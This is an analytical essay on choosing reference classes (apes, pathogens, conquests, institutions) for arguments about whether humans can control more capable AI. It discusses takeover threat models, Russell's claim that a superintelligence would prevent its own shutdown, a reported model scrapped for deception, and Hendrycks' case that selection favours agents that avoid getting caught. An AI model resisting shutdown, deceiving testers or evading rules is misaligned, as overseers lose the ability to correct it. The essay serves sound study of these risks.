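# Choosing Reference Classes for Arguments About Controlling More Capable Agents

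## Reference classes and the question of control

People do not yet have a long record of supervising an AI system that outperforms them at nearly everything. Arguments about whether they could supervise one therefore rely on comparisons with other species, diseases, firms and governments, human evolution, or earlier inventions. The choice matters a great deal because different comparisons lead to opposite conclusions.

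Two interviews from October 2026 used very different reference classes for AI. Elon Musk, who is himself developing AI, told the writer Walter Isaacson that if digital intelligence reached a million times the total of biological intelligence, it would be hard to imagine humans still controlling it. According to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a report on the interview by the Chinese news outlet 快科技, Musk said that chimpanzees cannot give humans orders and that humans will find it about as hard to make a far cleverer AI obey. Eleven days before that interview aired, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compared AI with earlier technologies on a New York Times podcast. Its host, Klein (2026), in *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, asked whether AI is comparable to electricity, the internet or the bicycle, or is closer to an alien mind, for which earlier technologies are no guide. Narayanan and his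 co-author Sayash Kapoor hold that AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough for people to have a road map already.

Musk and Narayanan were not replying to each other, and it is hard to see how they could have done so directly. Musk groups AI with minds that differ in ability, while Narayanan groups it with things people have invented. Each grouping is a *reference class*, a set of past cases that are considered similar to the current one and whose outcomes are used to estimate what will happen.

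### Counting cases

The *base rate* of a reference class is the share of its cases that had the outcome of interest. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes an interview in which Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, appealed to a base rate. He asked the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for examples in which "a much smarter thing is controlled by a much less smart thing", and Kantrowitz answered "Zero."

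A count of zero successes is only the numerator of a base rate. The denominator is the number of cases in which a much less intelligent party tried to control a much more intelligent one, and it is not obvious that chimpanzees ever tried. The cases must also be chosen before anyone looks at how they ended. Choosing them by how they ended, which statisticians call *selecting on the outcome*, makes the base rate meaningless, because a list of famous conquests will always show the conqueror winning.

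Even the count of zero is open to argument, because Hinton has offered a counterexample. Fortune (2025) reported that he said in August 2025 that people know of only one case in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one: a baby and its mother. Whether this example counts depends on what control means. Here *control* is the ability of one party to decide what another does and to correct or stop it, including when the other would prefer otherwise. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it cannot correct her plans or stop her from leaving the house, and it gets its way mostly because she already wants it to thrive. By this definition the baby has influence but little control. Hinton's proposal fits that reading, since it is to build AI that cares for people as a mother does and to give up on dominating it.

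*Oversight* means watching, judging and correcting an agent's work, and is one way of keeping control. The *capability gap* is the difference between two parties in the abilities that decide who gets their way. Those abilities need not be the ones an intelligence test measures, and much of the dispute over AI is about which abilities they are.

Many of the comparisons in this debate are *analogies*, which involve no counting. An analogy is an inference that what is true of one case is true of another because the two share certain features. The best known comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends on what humans do. An analogy fails when there is a *disanalogy*, a difference between the two cases that affects the conclusion. Gorillas are hairy and computers are not, but that difference is irrelevant here. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is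 Not an Argument*, focuses on differences that do matter, asking which properties of the animal case people are attributing to software and how they established them. Brock also complains that the gorilla comparison illustrates helplessness without explaining how a machine's accomplishments would give it power over people who oppose it.

Hinton's question to Kantrowitz takes the *outside view*: it estimates from the record of similar cases without modelling how this case works. The *inside view* models the causes at work in the case itself. Paul Christiano, who invented the standard method of training AI systems on human feedback, gave an inside-view argument in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises it. Christiano works through how AIs will learn once AI research speeds up sharply, and concludes that even a system trained wholly inside a data centre could have abilities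 that leave humans very little chance of controlling it. Without a slowdown, Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three. No chimpanzee appears in that reasoning, so a critic has to attack the account of training. A critic of Hinton's has to attack the list of cases. (Some people doubt that the outside view should have any say on a question this new.)

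### The reference class problem

One case belongs to many classes, and the classes can have different base rates. This is the *reference class problem*, and its textbook illustration is the Nixon diamond, which the computer scientists Raymond Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo discussed in 1981. Quakers are usually pacifists. Republicans are usually not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so what should someone who knows only this believe about whether Nixon was a pacifist? (The name comes from the diagram, with Nixon at the bottom, the two groups at the sides and pacifism at the top.)

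More data on Quakers and Republicans as separate groups would not help determine what share of Quaker Republicans are pacifists. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 Quakers (90 per cent) and 1,000 of 10,000 Republicans (10 per cent) are pacifists, and that 50 people belong to both groups. Those rates would be the same whether all 50 were pacifists or none were.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, proposed in 1949 that one should use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For Nixon, that would be Quaker Republicans, if someone had surveyed enough of them. The rule is sensible, and insurers do something similar when they price a policy by age and postcode together. But it leaves three difficulties unresolved.

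Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts Reichenbach's rule with the correction that one should not narrow a class by irrelevant attributes. Franklin's example is the American case *United States v. Shonubi*, in which a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had carried through New York's Kennedy airport on seven trips when he was not caught. The estimate used the average haul of Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi's day job was collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody thought the court should look for smugglers who were also toll collectors. That judgement came from background knowledge about smuggling and tolls, not from Reichenbach's rule.

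Narrower reference classes also tend to give less reliable statistics, because each added feature removes cases, and halving the error in an average takes four times as many. Reichenbach's rule sets no threshold for when statistics become reliable. Franklin mentions a video in which 18 of 20 cars run a red light. The obvious estimate for the next car is 90 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97. A count of zero is also weaker evidence than it seems when there are few cases. If less capable parties kept control 45 per cent of the time, five independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty.

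When the narrowest relevant class is empty, the rule gives no instruction about which wider class to fall back on. Franklin quotes an old puzzle about a man named Jones, who is a Texan and a philosopher. Of Texans, 99 per cent are millionaires; of philosophers, 1 per cent; and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. Neither class is narrower than the other in the sense the rule needs, because neither lies inside the other. Franklin calls this problem unsolved, and adds that where the estimates conflict any way of combining them is unreliable. (Franklin and the legal scholar Edward Cheng each propose statistical methods for choosing among classes, which work best where records are plentiful.)

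AI presents the same problem as Jones. The ideal reference class would be agents that people built and that are more capable across the board than the people overseeing them. That class has few members or none, so we have to drop one of these features. If we drop the requirement that people built them, the class includes many animals, among them Musk's chimpanzees. Dropping the capability requirement instead gives a class of machines, as Narayanan would have it. Reichenbach's rule allows either choice. Preferring one means deciding whether being built by people matters more to control than the capability gap does, which is most of what the two sides were already arguing about.

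The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem arises for frequentism's rivals as well as for frequentism. Frequentists define a probability as the share of cases in a class that have some outcome, so on their account Nixon has no probability of being a pacifist until somebody names the class. On the classical account, we divide the possibilities into equally likely ones and count them, but the answer depends on how we divide them. On the logical account, probability is a measure of how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis, so somebody still has to specify the evidence. On the propensity account, probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, but a single set-up fits many descriptions that go with different tendencies.

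Subjectivists, for whom a probability is a person's degree of belief, seem to avoid the reference class problem most easily. They can require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, which involves no reference class. Hájek replies that this minimal account leaves it unclear why anyone should act on the probabilities. If subjectivists add a further requirement, such as that beliefs match known frequencies, they must again choose which frequencies to use.

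Hájek thinks part of the problem dissolves. If every probability is a probability *given* something, then Nixon's chance of being a pacifist given that he was a Quaker can differ from his chance given that he was a Republican without contradiction. Hájek concedes that the practical question of which one to act on remains. A dispute in the philosophy of medicine has gone the same way. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors read probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient, to avoid difficulties of this kind. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that this misidentifies the issue, which is deciding what objective considerations should bear on the judgement. Forecasters who call their figure for AI takeover a personal credence face the same issue, because they still have to decide whether to count chimpanzees as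 a relevant case.

### Three questions in one

"Can we control it?" usually combines three questions. The question of goals is what goals a more capable agent will have. The question of control is whether a less capable party can keep control if those goals conflict with its own. The question of stakes is how bad it is if that party loses control. An agent is *misaligned* if its goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve, so for AI the question of goals is whether it will be misaligned.

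Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* covers goals, control and stakes in two sentences, which Cocke (2026) quotes in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*. Bostrom assumes an "unfriendly" superintelligence, which settles the question of goals. On control, he says "it would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences". He then concludes that our fate would be sealed, which is the claim about stakes. The gorillas are evidence for the claim about control at most.

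One can write the whole argument as a product:

P(disaster) = P(misaligned) × P(control lost, given misaligned) × P(disaster, given both)

This covers only one route to disaster, since people might also misuse an AI that obeys them perfectly, but it shows how much a single comparison can change the overall estimate. Someone who puts the three factors at 50, 80 and 50 per cent gets 20 per cent overall. If a flawless argument based on chimpanzees then persuades this person that humans are certain to lose any conflict with a misaligned AI, the middle factor rises to 100 per cent and the total to 25. The numbers are invented, but further proof that humans would lose such a conflict should make little difference to the estimate of anyone who already expects it.

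In his interview, Musk used chimpanzees to argue that humans would lose control, then used them again to argue that this might not be so bad. He reasoned that people do not generally go into the forest to interfere with chimpanzees, and that a superintelligent AI may have as little interest in governing people. This second argument is about goals and stakes, and it could be wrong even if humans would lose control.

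In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the host introduced Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AI to automate its own research soon, as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo objected that his claim was instead that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless AI companies slow down substantially. One part of the conversation, with the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, is about whether superintelligence will be like descendants or like invaders. In both comparisons, the people who were there first are no longer in charge, but the comparisons differ in what the newcomers want and how much the people they replace should mind.

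*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the case for AI as an extinction threat, only partly separates the questions. One of its key points is that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and another is that building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. The second point covers both whether people could control such an AI and how much harm it would do if they couldn't. A reader who thinks misaligned AI would win but then mostly ignore us therefore has no separate point on the list to reject.

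### The four main comparisons

Four comparisons come up more than any others. Three of them bear mainly on control and pull in different directions.

People who expect humans to lose control usually choose **humans and chimpanzees**, or humans and gorillas, as their reference class. They argue that a modest difference in intelligence let one species decide what happens to the other.

**Pathogens and hosts** support the opposite conclusion. A virus has no intelligence, yet it can kill a person who understands it well. People who doubt that intelligence determines who has power tend to cite cases like this.

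People who think oversight can work favor the reference class of **institutions and experts**. Boards, courts and ministries routinely direct engineers and doctors who know far more than they do. Economists call whoever delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*, and have studied at length what happens when the principal cannot see everything the agent does.

The case of evolution and humans bears on what goals an agent ends up with. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, yet humans invented contraception. People who expect AI to be misaligned take this as a warning that a system trained to meet one standard may not adopt that standard as its goal.

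## Humans, chimpanzees and other species

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the comparison with apes its usual name, the *gorilla problem*. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that some ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. Russell was still making the argument in December 2025, in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, an episode of the business podcast *The Diary Of A CEO*.

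In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that humans owe their dominant position to capabilities that other animals' brains lack, so machines that surpassed human brains in general intelligence could become extremely powerful, possibly beyond human control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, describes building agents much more intelligent than humans as "playing with fire". Carlsmith thinks chimpanzees with any say in the matter should have been careful about building humans, and that humans should be similarly careful about building more intelligent agents, whether those agents are machines or a new biological species.

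Put together, the argument runs:

1. Humans largely decide what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees.
2. They can do so because of cognitive advantages, since apes are physically stronger.
3. AI systems may come to have advantages of the same kind over humans.
4. So what happens to humans may come to depend on AI systems.

The argument does not require hostility, and few people bear gorillas any ill will. But it depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. Carlsmith uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and explicitly does not mean the ability to achieve one's objectives. If intelligence meant whatever lets one party get its way, humans would rule apes through intelligence by definition, and calling an AI more intelligent would assume the conclusion. Bostrom's working definition, which Brock quotes, is skill at finding means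 to an end, which comes closer to making the argument circular.

The claim that humans decide what happens to apes is mostly true, though Carlsmith notes that human control over other species has limits. People decide whether a wild gorilla's forest stays standing, but not when the gorilla eats or where it sleeps, and many of those who clear the land are not thinking about gorillas. Humans therefore control an animal's circumstances more than its actions. Humans who lost that much control to AI would still have lost most of what they care about, so the argument holds despite these limits.

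### Clever animals that rule nothing

The second premise is harder to defend. On The Diary Of A CEO, Russell called intelligence "the single most important factor to control planet Earth". Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong post, objects that humans and chimpanzees are a sample of one and looks for other pairs of species. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which are less intelligent but kill them fairly often. The writer, who claims no expertise in zoology, knows of no general pattern in which smarter animals are safe from less intelligent ones, wipe out those that threaten them, or control the local ecosystem.

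Humans also dominate gorillas, elephants and tigers, but these cases amount to one observation repeated, because humans are the dominant species in all of them. If something other than intelligence explains human success, it explains every case. Only pairs of species without humans could show whether intelligence leads to dominance or humans dominate for some other reason, and in those pairs the smarter animal does not tend to dominate.

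The post instead proposes that a qualitative threshold separates humans from all other animals, and that species above it beat species below it, while differences within either group matter much less. The writer considers it an open question whether a second threshold separates humans from future AI, and has seen no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident that one does. That seems right, but even a 10 per cent chance that humans are about to build something above such a threshold would be reason enough for caution.

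The writer Kevin Kelly has raised a related objection, that intelligence has many dimensions and so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, but that this does them little good. This answers Kelly, because one party can plainly dominate another without being better at everything. It also shows that an advantage in one mental ability can be useless in a struggle for power. Anyone who uses the comparison therefore has to say which abilities count, which was Brock's complaint.

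A commenter on the LessWrong post made a different argument against the idea that the cleverer party wins. Chess and Go reward the smarter player because one player's gain is the other's loss, but most dealings between real agents are repeated, and both sides can gain or both can lose. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price modelled animal contests this way in 1973. Two animals want a resource worth V. "Hawks" fight for it and risk an injury that costs C, while "doves" back down. If C is greater than V, the population settles at a share of V/C hawks, so if V is 2 and C is 10, one animal in five is a hawk. In the human version, Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly cannot swerve beats a rational opponent, however clever the opponent is.

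The weaker party in a game of Chicken has leverage only while it can still cause a crash. Gorillas have nothing to threaten humans with. Humans can currently cut the power to a data centre, but Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would anticipate this and take steps to prevent it, because it could not pursue its objective once switched off. If Russell is right, humans would lose this threat at about the time they needed it.

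### Where human power comes from

Most people who replied to the LessWrong post suggested what the threshold might be. Some proposed weapons, or shelter and stored food. The most popular answer was that humans pass on knowledge and add to it over generations, which chimpanzees hardly do.

In Bostrom's account, a modest advantage in general intelligence came first and led to language, technology and complex societies, and the advantage then compounded as each generation built on the last. Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, disputes the order. In Harvard Magazine (2023), he argues that the human capacity for culture did not "pop up as a byproduct of intelligence" but was itself a specialisation favoured by natural selection. Groups that kept and passed on more of what they had learned did better, and genes and culture shaped each other over more than a million years.

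Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, contrast this with the "Great Brain" theory, their name for the view that people invent things because individual brains have superior reasoning or raw processing power. They note that people have often invented the same thing independently, including calculus, radio and the telephone. We would expect this if the ingredients were already circulating and somebody was bound to combine them. Human ancestors gained about 56 billion neurons over two million years, and they argue that the extra neurons served mainly for learning from others and teaching them, not for solving problems alone.

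Some of the best evidence concerns people who had human brains but lacked the local culture. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich told Patel about European explorers who starved where foragers had lived for thousands of years. On one expedition in Australia the camels escaped, and central Australia now has a large population of feral camels, which can smell water a mile away and detoxify their own food. Henrich also said that male hunters in foraging societies run fastest and see best in their early twenties but bring home the most meat between 36 and 40, because it takes them that long to learn about the animals and their tracks.

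Neanderthals are harder to interpret. They had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and Henrich suggests that the newcomers may have been less able as individuals but lived in larger, better connected populations. This is possible, but brain size is a weak guide to ability (Henrich gives a correlation with IQ of only 0.24), so the Neanderthals' larger brains are not good evidence that a cleverer species lost. The Inuit and the Dorset are a clearer case because both were modern humans. The Inuit spread east from Alaska with dogs, sleds, whaling boats and bows, and eventually exterminated the Dorset, who had no bows. Henrich thinks the Dorset probably once had the better technology and lost it after their communities scattered and stopped talking to each other.

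Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a study that matched American patents with census records from 1880 to 1940. People in more populous counties produced more inventions per head, and the effect was larger where the population was more diverse. People with the same surname, and so roughly similar backgrounds, patented more when they lived in diverse counties. The researchers also used immigration caused by accidents such as a famine abroad or the route of a railway, which makes it less likely that the link arose because inventive places attracted a diverse population.

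This weakens the premise that humans rule through cognitive advantages less than it may seem, because the ability to absorb a culture is itself cognitive, and chimpanzees have little of it. It does more damage to the idea that humans rule because each human is a better problem-solver. Carlsmith concedes in a note that a single human, unaided and uneducated, might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The timing also favours Henrich's view. Anatomically modern humans have existed for some 200,000 years, but most of their power over other species has come since farming began about 12,000 years ago, and a great deal of it since the industrial revolution. The human brain barely changed over that time, so it cannot explain why human power grew when it did, though it can explain why chimpanzees did not gain similar power.

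### What AI would have to be better at

The case that AI can outdo humans in at least some abilities is easy to make. Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten the weakest human professional to never losing to the strongest. Carlsmith lists physical limits that apply to brains and not to computers. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs at some two billion cycles, about ten million times faster. (Those figures compare parts, and a cycle of a chip does not do the work of a neuron, so they don't mean that an AI thinks ten million times faster.)

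Being better at a task has not so far brought power over the people who set it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) describes how it could. AI would become much better at making decisions, people would hand over most decisions because they want good ones, and humans would end up no longer in control. The main counterargument AI Impacts lists is that people already own software far superior to them, some of which makes many decisions for them, and it has not generally disempowered them. A route planner fits this description, but it is superior at only one thing, as chimpanzees are at remembering digits. The ape comparison is about an advantage in whatever produces power, and here the two explanations of human success make different predictions.

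If individual intelligence explains human power, the danger from AI depends on how capable the best single system is. A million copies of a mediocre model could do a lot of routine work but would pose little danger. Overseers should then worry about the strongest model's scores and could worry much less about how many models are running.

If accumulated culture explains humans' advantage over chimpanzees, AIs could overtake people without being cleverer than them. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that everyone is overlooking AI's collective advantages, which don't depend on raw IQ. People can copy an AI, merge it with others and run it at any scale. A human expert takes twenty or thirty years to train and eventually dies, whereas one AI's lessons could go to every copy at once. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will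 work. If the cultural explanation is right, an overseer should look beyond individual test scores to how many systems share what they learn, how much they retain from one job to the next, and whether people can follow what the systems pass to one another.

Henrich's own theory gives reasons to doubt that a huge team of AIs would be as inventive as its headcount suggests. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that larger populations innovate more, but connection between people helps only up to a point. A population in constant contact can settle on an inferior solution and improve it so quickly that nobody develops the better one. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and largely vanished after Ford's Model T appeared in 1908. A team of copies of one model in permanent contact would be large and well connected but not very varied. When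 Patel put the case for AI teams to Henrich, Henrich was friendly and non-committal. Henrich worried that such teams would lose the copying errors and chance meetings that have produced many inventions, and that the system would be too uniform to receive outside shocks. Henrich also worried about copying that is too faithful, because a way of working that succeeds now may fail a decade later, but thought that running many different variants could fix this.

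The cultural explanation also supports a more reassuring view. The LessWrong post suggests that the great divide was between accumulating knowledge and not accumulating it. Humans already accumulate knowledge, and doing so better may matter less than doing it at all. AI systems also learned most of what they know from human writing. One commenter doubts that the code and computers for a modern language model would have been much use in 1950, with no internet to train it on. Humans can also read at least some of what AIs produce, which chimpanzees could never do with human knowledge.

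A difference in speed could undo much of that reassurance. Another commenter imagines waking for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed within a few of those days. The commenter would still belong to the same species and have access to the same libraries, but the world would seem to move about thirty times faster. If the cultural explanation is right, the main question is whether a difference in speed can amount to a new threshold, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't help answer it.

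### Conquests of humans by humans

History, unlike zoology, offers many cases in which both sides belonged to the same species. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects historical parallels for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong, beginning with takeovers. Pizarro and a few hundred Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa and dismantled a state of millions. Portugal, a small and rather poor kingdom, used better ships and cannon to force concessions from much larger states around the Indian Ocean. The Normans took England in 1066, and the Bolsheviks took Petrograd in 1917 by occupying its telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations.

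Miller compares Pizarro's men to a small, "cognitively superior" system, but there is no reason to think they were born cleverer than the Inca. They had steel, horses, ships and a practised method of conquest, and they arrived during a civil war among people already weakened by disease. The gap was in technology and organisation, which fits Henrich's explanation better than Russell's. Miller's list of takeovers also includes rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes in Guam, which did not spread by outsmarting other species. Because the list mixes different kinds of advantage, it cannot isolate what intelligence contributes.

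Miller openly selected the cases on the outcome, pairing each danger with precedents "where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm". This is a legitimate way to show that something can happen. Pizarro's conquest, for example, refutes the claim that a few hundred people can never bring down an empire, but it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. A commenter made this point and asked for cases in which bodies and societies defend themselves, noting that most cancers and parasites have not stopped life from flourishing and that most governments are not controlled by their national guard. The reply conceded that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger.

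Many cases are missing from Miller's list. In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman (2019) argues that Europeans had no general military superiority between about 1500 and the late eighteenth century. Disease accounted for much of their success in the Americas, and elsewhere they got by through deferring to strong Asian and African states. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of the book, adds that the Ottomans, Mughals, Safavids and Chinese were building vast land empires in the same centuries, while Europeans in Africa and Asia mostly secured small footholds on the coast. A Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese invasion force in 1578, and the king of Portugal died in the battle. Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896, during the Scramble for Africa, which Miller lists as a single success for the stronger side.

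Portugal's place on the list also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as winning. Miller counts the Portuguese as dominant because they controlled shipping and extorted good terms, but they failed if winning means ruling the people of India. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) uses the same history. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports in the Indian Ocean for Portugal, had no epidemic to help him, so disease cannot be the whole explanation of European success. But he took ports, while Cortés and Pizarro, who took empires, did have the help of epidemics. Kokotajlo, who was not writing as a historian, warned that the cases may be suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

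Conquests are most suggestive about how a stronger side gains control. Most of the soldiers who fought for Cortés were local people with grievances against the Aztecs. In 1644 a Ming general, Wu Sangui, opened a pass in the Great Wall to the Manchus to get their help against rebels, and the Manchus stayed to rule China. The East India Company acquired much of its power in India through alliances and rights to collect tax. In each case, some people on the weaker side helped the stronger side gain power, for their own reasons. A company that gives an AI system more authority to beat a competitor is doing something similar, regardless of how often conquests have failed.

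### When the weaker party does the designing

The apes and the conquests show that a capability gap can decide who rules, even when the weaker party is more numerous or physically stronger. But in none of these cases did the weaker party design the stronger one, so they cannot show what happens when it does. Carlsmith gives this difference more weight than the point about mice. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans will control many parts of the process that produces an AI. Russell acknowledges the difference with the word "accidentally", and Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that humans have one advantage over the gorillas: "we get to make the first move."

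A fair animal comparison would need apes that bred humans over many generations, kept the docile ones and stopped when the apes became nervous. No apes have done this. Humans have bred dogs and cattle in roughly this way, but those animals are less capable than humans, so they provide little evidence about designing a more capable agent.

The closest cases in Miller's collection come much later, among creations that drifted away from their makers. Henry VIII broke with Rome, but his daughter Mary I restored Catholicism. Puritans founded Harvard in 1636 to train ministers, and over the centuries it became a place they would barely have recognised. These people shaped what came after them, but that was not enough to keep it as they intended. However, the list is again selective, because it leaves out heirs who carried on as their parents wished. The makers were also usually dead by the time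 things changed, whereas a living developer can examine what it has made and decide not to use it.

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Russell commented, "I think it's about time." Apes never had the chance to test early humans and reject them. But OpenAI presumably didn't set out to build a deceptive model, so its control over the design had partly failed, and testing caught the problem. Testing offers this protection only as long as it can reveal a bad model and the company is willing to act on the results. Carlsmith leaves open whether humans will have adequate control over how AI is built, and finds the analogy between evolution and machine learning somewhat sobering.

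## Pathogens and other cases in which the less capable party has power

Evolution shaped mothers to look after their babies, and Hinton thinks AI developers should aim for the same result. Apes had no such opportunity with humans, because they did not design them. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, quotes Hinton calling mother and baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He has made this point since at least 2023, but lately with more caution. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said only that there are "not many examples in nature", according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. He also compared human oversight of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

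In an interview with TMTPost, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton explained why a baby has power over its mother. He said evolution shaped mothers strongly so that babies would survive. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she genuinely cares about it. Hinton says technology executives imagine themselves as the boss and AI as a brilliant assistant, which he considers hopeless once the assistant is far cleverer than the boss. He wants developers to build AI that cares about people more than itself, with AI in the role of the mother and humans in the role of the baby.

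An AI that could rewrite its own code could remove its care for people. Hinton replies that it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts, because the baby would suffer. This is plausible, but an AI that cared only about something harmful would be equally unwilling to change. Developers would therefore have to get the caring right before the AI was powerful enough to resist correction. Hinton also expects some AIs to go rogue, and thinks only caring AIs could protect people from them. At a conference in Toronto, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*.

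Nobody has shown that developers can build such an AI. When a Canadian senator asked Hinton about it in February 2026, he answered, "We don't even know if it is possible" (Senate of Canada, 2026). Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports Hinton saying that people will not keep control by outthinking AI, but might make it benevolent because they are still in control now.

### Harming, influencing and steering

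Readers who wrote to The Guardian offered coronaviruses, slavery and political oppression as other examples of the less intelligent getting the better of the more intelligent. Hinton brought up Covid himself in an interview with Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, but dismissed it as an example because a virus is "not in charge" and makes no decisions about what should happen.

Being in charge is one of several kinds of power. One party can also *harm* another by leaving it worse off, *influence* it by changing its behavior in any direction, or *steer* it by getting it to do a particular thing that serves the first party's ends. Control, as defined earlier, requires the ability to correct and stop the other party as well as steer it.

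Covid did enormous harm and had enormous influence. In April 2020 governments were telling roughly half the world's population to stay at home. But staying at home slowed the virus's spread, so Covid influenced people's behavior without steering it. Making people cough comes closer to steering, because coughing spreads the virus. Hinton is therefore right that Covid was not in charge, but Covid does show that intelligence doesn't protect its owner from everything less intelligent.

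Slavery and political oppression involve both steering and control. Enslavers decided what other people did all day and used violence to correct and stop them. Many enslaved people must have been cleverer than their enslavers, so the cleverer individual does not always win. But the two groups did not differ in intelligence, and the enslavers had the guns, the courts and the patrols. Several American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, which suggests that enslavers wanted to preserve a gap in knowledge. The enslavers were the more capable party in the abilities that mattered. A dictator with a loyal army is too, though advisers have deposed many rulers.

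These human cases show that a party can dominate people as intelligent as itself if it has other advantages. Humans have some of those advantages over AI today, since they own the computers and the power stations. But the cases can't show that such advantages would outweigh a large gap in intelligence, because no such gap existed.

A different problem with the coronavirus example is that the features that make a virus dangerous suggest comparing it to AI rather than to humans. As an answer to Hinton, the example implies that people might constrain a cleverer AI because a virus with no intelligence can constrain people. But a virus gets its power from copying itself in vast numbers, changing quickly and having no leader whom anyone could capture or persuade. Humans reproduce slowly and barely change from one century to the next. AI systems are much better placed on every count, and Hinton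 told Lazarus that a stored copy can even run again on a new computer after the old one dies. With AI in the virus's place, the example suggests that AI might constrain people.

### AI in the place of the pathogen

The best-known version of this argument comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

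- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

AI agents plausibly meet all three. Companies will use different agents, developers will base new agents on old ones, and customers will copy the agents that do best. None of this requires DNA. The Price equation, which describes how a trait changes under selection, doesn't mention genes at all. If each copy inherits the trait unchanged, it reduces to:

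change in average trait = Cov(copies made, trait) ÷ average number of copies made

Suppose half of all AI agents follow the rule "never break the law" and half follow "don't get caught breaking the law", which is Hendrycks' example of a weaker constraint. Score the weaker rule as 1 and the stricter rule as 0. Suppose also that agents with the weaker rule win more business and so leave two copies each, while the others leave one. The covariance between score and number of copies is then 0.25, and the average number of copies is 1.5. Dividing the covariance by the average gives the increase in the weaker rule's share, which is about 17 percentage points, from 50 per cent to about 67. After ten rounds the share is above 99.9 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a commercial advantage could change a whole population of agents without anyone intending it. Hendrycks adds that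 AI generations could be so short that millions might pass in a human lifetime.

In this argument, "selfish" behaviour spreads an agent's information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. Hendrycks illustrates it with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has to get from an ant into a grazing animal. It makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke is a better counterexample to Hinton's claim than Covid is, because it actually steers its host and has a far simpler nervous system than the ant. But it can steer the ant in only one way, and could not send it after cows that had moved to another field.

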